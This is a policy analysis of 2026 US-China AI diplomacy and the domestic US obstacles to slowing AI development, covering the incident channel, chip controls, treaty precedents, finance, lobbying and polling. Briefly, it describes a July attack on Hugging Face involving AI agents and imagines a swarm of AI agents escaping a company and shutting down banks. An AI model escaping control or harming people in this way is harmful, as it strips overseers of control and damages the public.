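The two governments held one round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then stopped for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first new session took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. It was part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

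After the visit, each government published a list of results, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). According to both, the two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by the end of November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

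The lists differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The name itself hardly matters, but one government announced an agreement that the other's official text leaves out, which is a reason to be careful with any claim that only one side has made.

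The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Trump's adviser Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two countries could agree on a limit without the UN, but it would probably need inspectors with access to American companies, and Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

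Some people who don't expect a slowdown still support the talks. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in them even if it doesn't trust China or slow its own development. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could reveal something about China's progress and weaknesses. The dialogue was probably easy to agree on because neither government had to give up anything it wanted to build.

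### An incident channel without rules

The channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

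Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Under that standard, Washington could reasonably have decided that Beijing didn't need to know about the July attack on Hugging Face, which hit a private company and did little economic damage. But Chinese developers could have learned from an early account of the attack.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested fuller rules in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"). The two countries would first define what counts as a major risk and which behavior counts as a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen to a government that failed to report one. A penalty for failing to report would be the first in any AI agreement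 between the two countries.

Bessent has suggested some overlapping topics for future talks, such as how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

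*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should start talking before an emergency. Recent history supports this. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In the September list, the two militaries promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which might make such refusals less likely.

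The dialogue has met once, in September, and neither government seems to have announced that the November session took place. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described it as scheduled for that month. In the article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires reviews before release, so a common rule could require more of Washington than of Beijing. Such a rule would not stop either country from training more capable models.

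### What the two sides said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke recounts in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026).

The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the account does not list this among the things he and Trump agreed. They did agree to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could eventually include AI.

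On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could oppose global rules and still want guardrails with China alone. But no one has yet said what the "joint guardrails" are, so they could be anything from a shared list of tests to a limit on training.

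The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the rule to "any military decisions" at one point in the interview and only to a "major military operation" at another. A drone that picks its own target would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

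Neither government put this understanding into a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither has explained how it would work. Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly in 2024 that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would go further if it exists in the form Bessent described, but it would apply to how militaries use AI and would not slow AI research.

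Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among their unsettled disputes. Negotiating over these could lead to a bigger deal.

### Trading chip controls for a joint slowdown

Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to throttle China's AI development by cutting off what it needs, most obviously chips. Washington would then offer to ease the restrictions if China agreed to pace development jointly with the United States.

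The logic is easiest to see with made-up numbers. As in RAND's example, suppose that winning the race is worth 10 points and coming second is worth 2, and that a race costs each country 1 point in danger. China has a 40% chance of winning at present and a 10% chance if the United States throttles it. A deal between equals gives both countries an even chance of coming first, without the danger. Here is what China could expect:

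| American policy | China races | China signs |
|---|---|---|
| No throttling, and a deal that keeps China second | 4.2 | 2 |
| Throttling whatever China does, and a deal that keeps China second | 1.8 | 2 |
| Throttling unless China signs, and a deal between equals | 1.8 | 6 |

Amodei's plan is close to the middle row, because he wants to keep export controls on chips even while the two countries cooperate. In that row, China gains only 0.2 points by signing, and it would race if it thought its chance of winning despite the controls was above 12.5%. In the last row, China gains 4.2 points, because signing would end the controls.

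But throttling also makes racing more attractive to the United States. With China held to a 10% chance, Washington could expect 8.2 points from the race and only 6 from the deal it had offered. It would honor the offer only if it thought the danger would take away more than 3.2 points. Chinese officials could work this out too, and would want assurance that the controls would end. The threat is therefore most useful to an American government that already fears superintelligence, which the present one does not.

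Congress could make the offer harder to believe by passing the chip controls Amodei wants, because a president can't easily lift restrictions that are written into law. In 1974, Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union, largely because the Soviets limited Jewish emigration. The restrictions applied to Russia until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. A law meant to support a deal would have to specify what China must do to end the controls.

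The November rule on rented chips is more flexible. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, apparently without any offer attached, but the US government could still grant more licenses in return for a Chinese commitment. If it eased its limits on chip sales, it could allow sales only to data centers that both countries monitor, which would reward China and help inspectors.

Beijing objects to Amodei's plan as containment, and would surely object to a threat of tighter restrictions on the same grounds. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. There is some evidence for this. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy with a license, while it builds its own supply. If China doesn't want the chips it can already buy, it has less reason to value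 an offer of more. Bessent also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, the threat will work for some time, but it will weaken as they improve.

China can also retaliate. In October 2025, after Washington extended its export controls to more Chinese companies, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide need for magnets and electronics. Both governments soon suspended their measures for a year, and in September 2026 Trump and Xi endorsed extending the truce. Goldstein and Salib could cite this as proof that export controls are negotiable. The episode also suggests that if the United States tried to slow China down, both sides could end up dropping their threats without placing any limit on AI.

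In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that AI safety should stay out of trade bargaining altogether, because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". This is good advice for the incident channel, since neither country should withhold a warning because of a tariff. It is hard to follow in a deal to slow AI development, because the deal would have to settle how many AI chips each country may have, and those chips are already at the center of the trade dispute.

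### Nuclear treaties followed parity and satellites

Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned some nuclear tests. They could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 ban left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

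By then, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up after being far behind in the early 1960s, and both countries had acquired satellites that could photograph missile silos. The 1972 agreements banned interference with those satellites. Inspectors did not visit missile sites regularly until a 1987 treaty.

This history supports Goldstein and Salib on one point, since Moscow accepted limits on its missiles once those limits no longer made it permanently weaker. But the first limits came nine years after the hotline, and Washington and Beijing may not have that long if Lifland's group is right that AI research could become fully automated in 2027.

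An AI deal would be harder to verify than a missile deal, because satellites can count silos but can't show what a data center is computing. By 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and destroy the other in return, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much, whereas a few months of hidden progress in AI might be decisive. Parity may therefore help less with AI than it did with missiles. It would make a deal easier for China to sign but, in Gan's model, harder to keep.

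Missiles also earned no money, so limiting them saved both governments a great deal. Limiting AI would deprive companies of some of their most valuable future products.

### The ozone treaty had substitutes and trade penalties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments phased them out. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

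Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and the largest manufacturers expected to sell the replacements. Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not keep using them simply by refusing to sign. Poorer countries got extra time, and later money, to switch.

The trade penalties carry over fairly well to AI. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would deny chips to countries that refuse to join. But such penalties work on outsiders once the main producers have agreed among themselves. They could bring in countries such as the United Arab Emirates after Washington and Beijing had a deal, though they would do much less to produce that deal.

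AI has no obvious substitute. Specialized tools, such as better medical scanners, could replace superintelligence for some purposes, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wants a decisive military advantage. The refrigerants phased out under the Montreal Protocol were easier to give up in this respect, because no government expected them to make it dominant.

The treaty also had an unusually good way to detect violations. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Beijing cracked down. The stations could measure the gas without China's permission because it drifted across the border, whereas a secret AI training run releases nothing so distinctive.

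### The biological weapons ban had no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, which employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it because they had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the cause in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn commercial and defense secrets. American AI companies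 could object to inspections under an AI agreement for the same reason.

A ban on large training runs would be easier to check than the Biological Weapons Convention, because inspectors can count chips, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. A ban on research into better algorithms would be about as hard to check as the convention.

The military understanding that Bessent described is also hard to verify. An inspector could watch a soldier approve every strike during an exercise and still not know whether the software could fire without approval in a war. Somebody could remove the approval requirement in minutes. The understanding may still be worth having, because both armies have their own reasons not to lose control of their weapons, but neither country should rely on the other to keep to it.

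The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, even though the treaty had no verification, because it had already renounced biological weapons three years earlier after deciding that it did not need them. Neither Washington nor Beijing has decided that it does not need frontier AI.

### Would a shared accident change the calculation?

Accidents have produced agreements before. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They must provide details including the time, place and likely cause. The AI incident channel lacks similar requirements.

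After Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents but did not agree to stop building reactors. Washington and Beijing have so far responded to AI incidents in a similar way. Even their dialogue did not result from the attack on Hugging Face, since Trump and Xi had agreed to restart talks two months before the attack.

A worse accident might do more to bring about a deal, depending on whom both governments blamed. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and shut down banks in both countries, and investigators could show that nobody had ordered it. Each government would have direct evidence that its own AI was a threat to it. In the payoff example, the penalty for danger might rise above 3.2 points, and Washington would then prefer an equal deal to a race it expected to win.

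If the same swarm damaged only Chinese banks, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Even without such a mistake, governments can see an incident as a reason to race. Bessent argued in November that keeping American labs ahead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Agreeing on how to investigate incidents together could therefore matter more than a fast hotline, because it could help both governments reach the same explanation.

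Moscow denied the accident at Sverdlovsk for thirteen years, and an AI company or a government could hide a failure inside a data center more easily than a city could hide an outbreak. The two countries could make such failures harder to hide now by giving outside investigators access to serious incidents, as OpenAI did with METR. If they wait for a disaster too large to hide, they may not be able to contain it.

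## What stands in the way inside the United States

Even if China offered to slow down on terms the US government liked, the government would still have to restrain American companies. Five of them have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, and no federal law clearly lets anyone order a company to stop training a model. But most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 voters elected a Congress that is much more eager to regulate it.

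### Trillions of dollars in promises

Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion in spending commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is rough because the companies report their commitments differently and some of the money is not for data centers.

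By July, big technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). That money is gone whether or not AI slows down, so it is no reason to continue. Commitments to future payments are a more serious obstacle, because a company with a 30-year lease generally owes the rent even if a new law leaves the building without a use.

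Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). The total is about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

The increase of $330 billion equals roughly 1% of the US economy. It adds less than that to growth, since many of the chips come from Taiwan and some of the data centers are abroad. But a government that stopped construction would lose the earlier spending as well as the increase, a total of $740 billion, or over 2% of the economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's part, because it includes ordinary office software, but it explains why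 a president might hesitate to stop construction.

### Borrowed money and share prices

The buildout has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. Reuters reported in "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part could spread to others.

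Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are an example of circular financing. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Amazon for cloud services under a ten-year contract. If a law stopped Anthropic from training new models, Amazon could lose both a customer and part of the value of its investment.

Many ordinary savers would lose money too. In late 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. A 30% fall in their share prices would cut the index and many retirement accounts by about 10%.

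Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November elections, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI development, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Investors also feared that AI spending would not pay off, so the fall is a poor measure of what a slowdown would cost. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never earn a return. If Gartner is right, investors would suffer some of these losses even without a slowdown, but politicians who had just voted for one would probably get the blame.

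### Construction and training are separate targets

A ban on building data centers would hurt builders, chipmakers, power companies and anyone who had lent them money. A limit on training would hurt far fewer people, because data centers could still earn money by using the same chips to run existing models for customers.

A strict limit would be a large change for AI developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. Under such a limit, companies like OpenAI would have a lot of spare capacity and would need to find customers for it. They would probably find many, since computing power is scarce, but some customers may be waiting for better models.

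Investors in the frontier companies would lose the most from a training limit. Basu reports that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A valuation that high depends on models that nobody has built yet. A halt might destroy much of it, though a 60- to 90-day waiting period would hardly affect it.

But a pause that allowed construction to continue would be the hardest to keep, because chips would pile up while it lasted, even though it would cost investors the least.

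### What $79 million bought

The AI industry tried to influence the 2026 elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

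The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

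After that the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used election filings to show that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In one of those races, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

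This was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the results don't prove that the money was useless. The industry can also easily afford to spend more, since the whole election effort cost less than the roughly $84 million that its four largest spenders budget for capital investment every hour. But AI companies disagree about safeguards, which weakens the industry's opposition to pacing. They are more united against a halt, which even Anthropic opposes.

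### Efforts to override state laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the industry still needs Congress to do that.

The state laws mostly require transparency, so losing them would not speed up AI much today, but it would matter more for what states could do next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, which could try to impose a waiting period or a safety-case rule if Congress did not. The companies would surely sue, and might argue that a single state cannot regulate training in data centers across the country.

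Democrats could accept a national standard in exchange for stricter rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections will leave the patchwork of state laws in place but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. For supporters of pacing, this trade would be worthwhile only if the federal rules were stronger than any the states were likely to pass.

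### The military as a customer

The armed forces want the best models too. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. The contracts are tiny for these companies, but they give the Pentagon an interest in the next generation of models.

Pacing AI development would make the Pentagon wait a few months longer for each new system, whereas a halt would make it do without new systems indefinitely and trust inspectors to make sure that China did the same. The Pentagon might demand an exemption for military projects, but that would let the most dangerous part of the race continue.

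### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). When they take over in January 2027, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who rejected a moratorium in September, will lose the speakership.

AsiaOne reports that Democrats plan bills to protect consumers from rising electricity costs, require independent tests of advanced AI and clarify when companies are liable for harm. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, also wants them to pass the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. None of the plans AsiaOne describes would directly slow AI development, but independent testing would be a step toward controlling its pace, because the government needs someone to assess a model before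 it can hold it back.

Before the elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 35 House Republicans and up to 13 Republican senators to reach those numbers. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes just to get to Trump's desk, which would require about six Republicans.

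Members of Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass every year, as the analyst Ed Mills suggests. Vetoing the annual defense bill to stop an AI rule would be politically riskier for a president than vetoing a standalone AI bill, and Congress might override the veto. On 1 January 2021, Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defense bill he opposed partly because it left internet companies' legal protections in place. Mills thinks that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate".

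Some Republicans already want strict rules. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would also require the Energy Department to plan for superintelligence, with nationalization among the options. It will expire with the current Congress unless it passes in the next few weeks, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

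Congressional committees can act without the president. Their new Democratic chairs will be able to demand documents and make company heads testify under oath. Senator Ed Markey says technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hearings do not slow AI development by themselves, but they could show how often models misbehave inside the companies. Outsiders get most of their information about this from the companies and the evaluators they allow in.

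### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to start a large training run before July, they might be breaking the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less, and agreeing to delay a product looks a lot like that. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and customers who sue can win three times their losses.

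The companies would say they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978 from a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that whether competition is good for the public is a question for Congress, not for an industry to decide privately.

A court might treat AI differently, since the companies would still compete on price and the delay would be short. But few company lawyers would want to test that in court. This is presumably why Amodei wants the government's help with coordination.

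Each company may still slow down alone and announce it. Companies may also lobby together for a law, and they can usually share safety tests. If they wanted something closer to a joint delay, the Justice Department could issue a letter saying it did not plan to sue, but customers and states could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers better protection, because it gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The government used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies.

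The Trump administration could largely remove antitrust law as an obstacle to companies slowing down together, without needing Congress. Trump's advisers say companies can slow down whenever they like, and this change would let them coordinate. Antitrust would also stop being an obstacle if a law required every company to wait, because each would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its competitors.

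### What a president can order alone

A president can restrict chip exports, as Trump's administration did with its November rule, and can decide which AI products the government buys. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reporting of large training runs. But Trump revoked that rule on his first day back in office, and the next president can undo any president's orders just as easily.

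Ordering a private company to stop training is much harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Bessent has said the administration could intervene if a lab ignored safety concerns, but a company that refused to comply could cite that ruling. The main law on economic emergencies is also a weak basis for such an order, because it covers threats that come largely from abroad.

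In practice, a company might obey anyway. If it refused, it would risk losing government contracts and export licenses, and Trump has shown that he is willing to use such pressure. Pressure could work for a short pause in an emergency. A halt lasting years would need a law, if only because it would have to survive a change of president.

### Getting a deal with China through the Senate

A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators voted and 54 Democrats were in favor, a president would also need 13 Republicans. In 1999, the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests; only 48 senators supported it.

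There are easier routes than a treaty. Congress can approve an agreement as an ordinary law, as it did with the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that limited the number of nuclear missiles. A president can also make a deal without any vote, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. Trump left that deal three years later, so China would have good reason to want an agreement approved by a vote.

A deal that let Chinese inspectors into American data centers would probably need a law, because the data centers are private property. Congress passed a similar law in 1998, after the United States joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. It lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner objects.

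Trump's veto matters much less for a deal with China, since he would be asking Congress to approve his own agreement. Republican senators who would oppose such a deal from a Democratic president might well vote for one from Trump. A joint slowdown could therefore be easier to get through Congress than a purely American one, if Trump wanted it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The best recent poll, by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, asked 2,140 adults in late September whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

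The administration's main argument, the need to compete with China, had less support in the same poll than other goals for AI policy. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

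Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, even though it is easier to say that AI is moving too fast than to support a law to slow it. That share is up six points since December 2025, and 61% of Republicans agree, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

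People are more willing to rule out superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of voters opposed companies building it, which fits the Future of Life Institute's earlier poll. Someone can want better chatbots and still oppose superintelligence. A politician could use these polls to defend pacing AI development now and banning superintelligence later, but could hardly use them to defend shutting down today's AI companies.

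Navigator Research found that voters still rank AI below inflation and the economy. Voters also haven't settled on which party would handle AI well, and 39% trust neither. A member of Congress who ignores the issue can probably still win reelection, except in a district with a data center nearby.

### The revolt against data centers

Opposition to data centers is more intense, because people can see and hear them. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose the restrictive side in 40. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. Nationally, 42% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that limiting construction was very important or the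 most important issue to them (*Where the candidates stand on AI*, Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Most of these voters worry about electricity, water, land and noise. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, so local bans delay the buildout and raise its cost without stopping it. They also do little to prevent dangerous training. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, but a site just under that limit could run about 17,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under six months.

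State governments could do more. A Texas tax break for data centers may cost the state $3.3 billion, and its newly elected senator, James Talarico, wants to end the break. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Texas is one of the main places where companies are building data centers, so they would find a moratorium there much harder to avoid than one in Piqua.

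In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. The moratorium would do more economic damage than any other option short of closing existing sites, and companies could still train whatever they liked on the chips they have. Slower growth in compute would make a pause easier to maintain, but China would keep building, so the American lead in compute would shrink.

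### Jobs and the courts

Worry about jobs could win support for a pause from people who never think about superintelligence. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and AI is a possible cause, according to a study that Axios covered in "1m+ missing jobs" (November 2026). But voters who blame AI will want to limit how employers use it, and a pause in training would not stop employers from replacing people with the models they already have. Unions and safety campaigners could still support the same bill if it slowed both training and the replacement of workers.

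California opened another route on 16 November by suing OpenAI. The state alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards". The suit does not require action by Congress, and it is consistent with Bessent's view that OpenAI's managers were responsible. If California wins, every developer will have a reason to test its agents more carefully, which takes time. But the case could last for years, and a federal law that overrides state rules might block similar suits.

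### Which slowdowns the obstacles block

| Obstacle | Effect on pacing | Effect on a pause or halt |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and debt | Small, because data centers keep earning money | Large, and largest if construction stops |
| Industry money | Divided between the two networks | Neither network wants a halt |
| The military | A short wait for each model | Strong resistance, or a demand for an exemption |
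| Antitrust law | Blocks private agreements, but not a law | The same |
| Trump's veto | Blocks a law unless Congress overrides him or uses a bill he needs | The same, unless he negotiates the deal himself |
| Senate vote on treaties | Irrelevant to domestic rules | Applies to a formal treaty, though Congress could approve a deal as an ordinary law |

Trump is the main obstacle to pacing AI development. The money invested in AI is a much smaller obstacle than it seems, because nearly all of the new infrastructure would stay in use under a waiting period or a safety-case rule. A long halt would still face economic obstacles even if Trump changed his mind, and it has less public support than pacing.

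Since September, opponents of a slowdown have lost the House and the Senate, and they have less confidence in campaign money. But the AI companies' commitments have kept growing, and Trump, who leaves office in January 2029, has accepted only voluntary guardrails. Vice President JD Vance, who could succeed him, said the companies' calls for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse".

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat drafting a bill on independent testing, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028. If Lifland's group is right that AI research could be fully automated in 2027, the rules that matter most would have to pass while Trump can still veto them.
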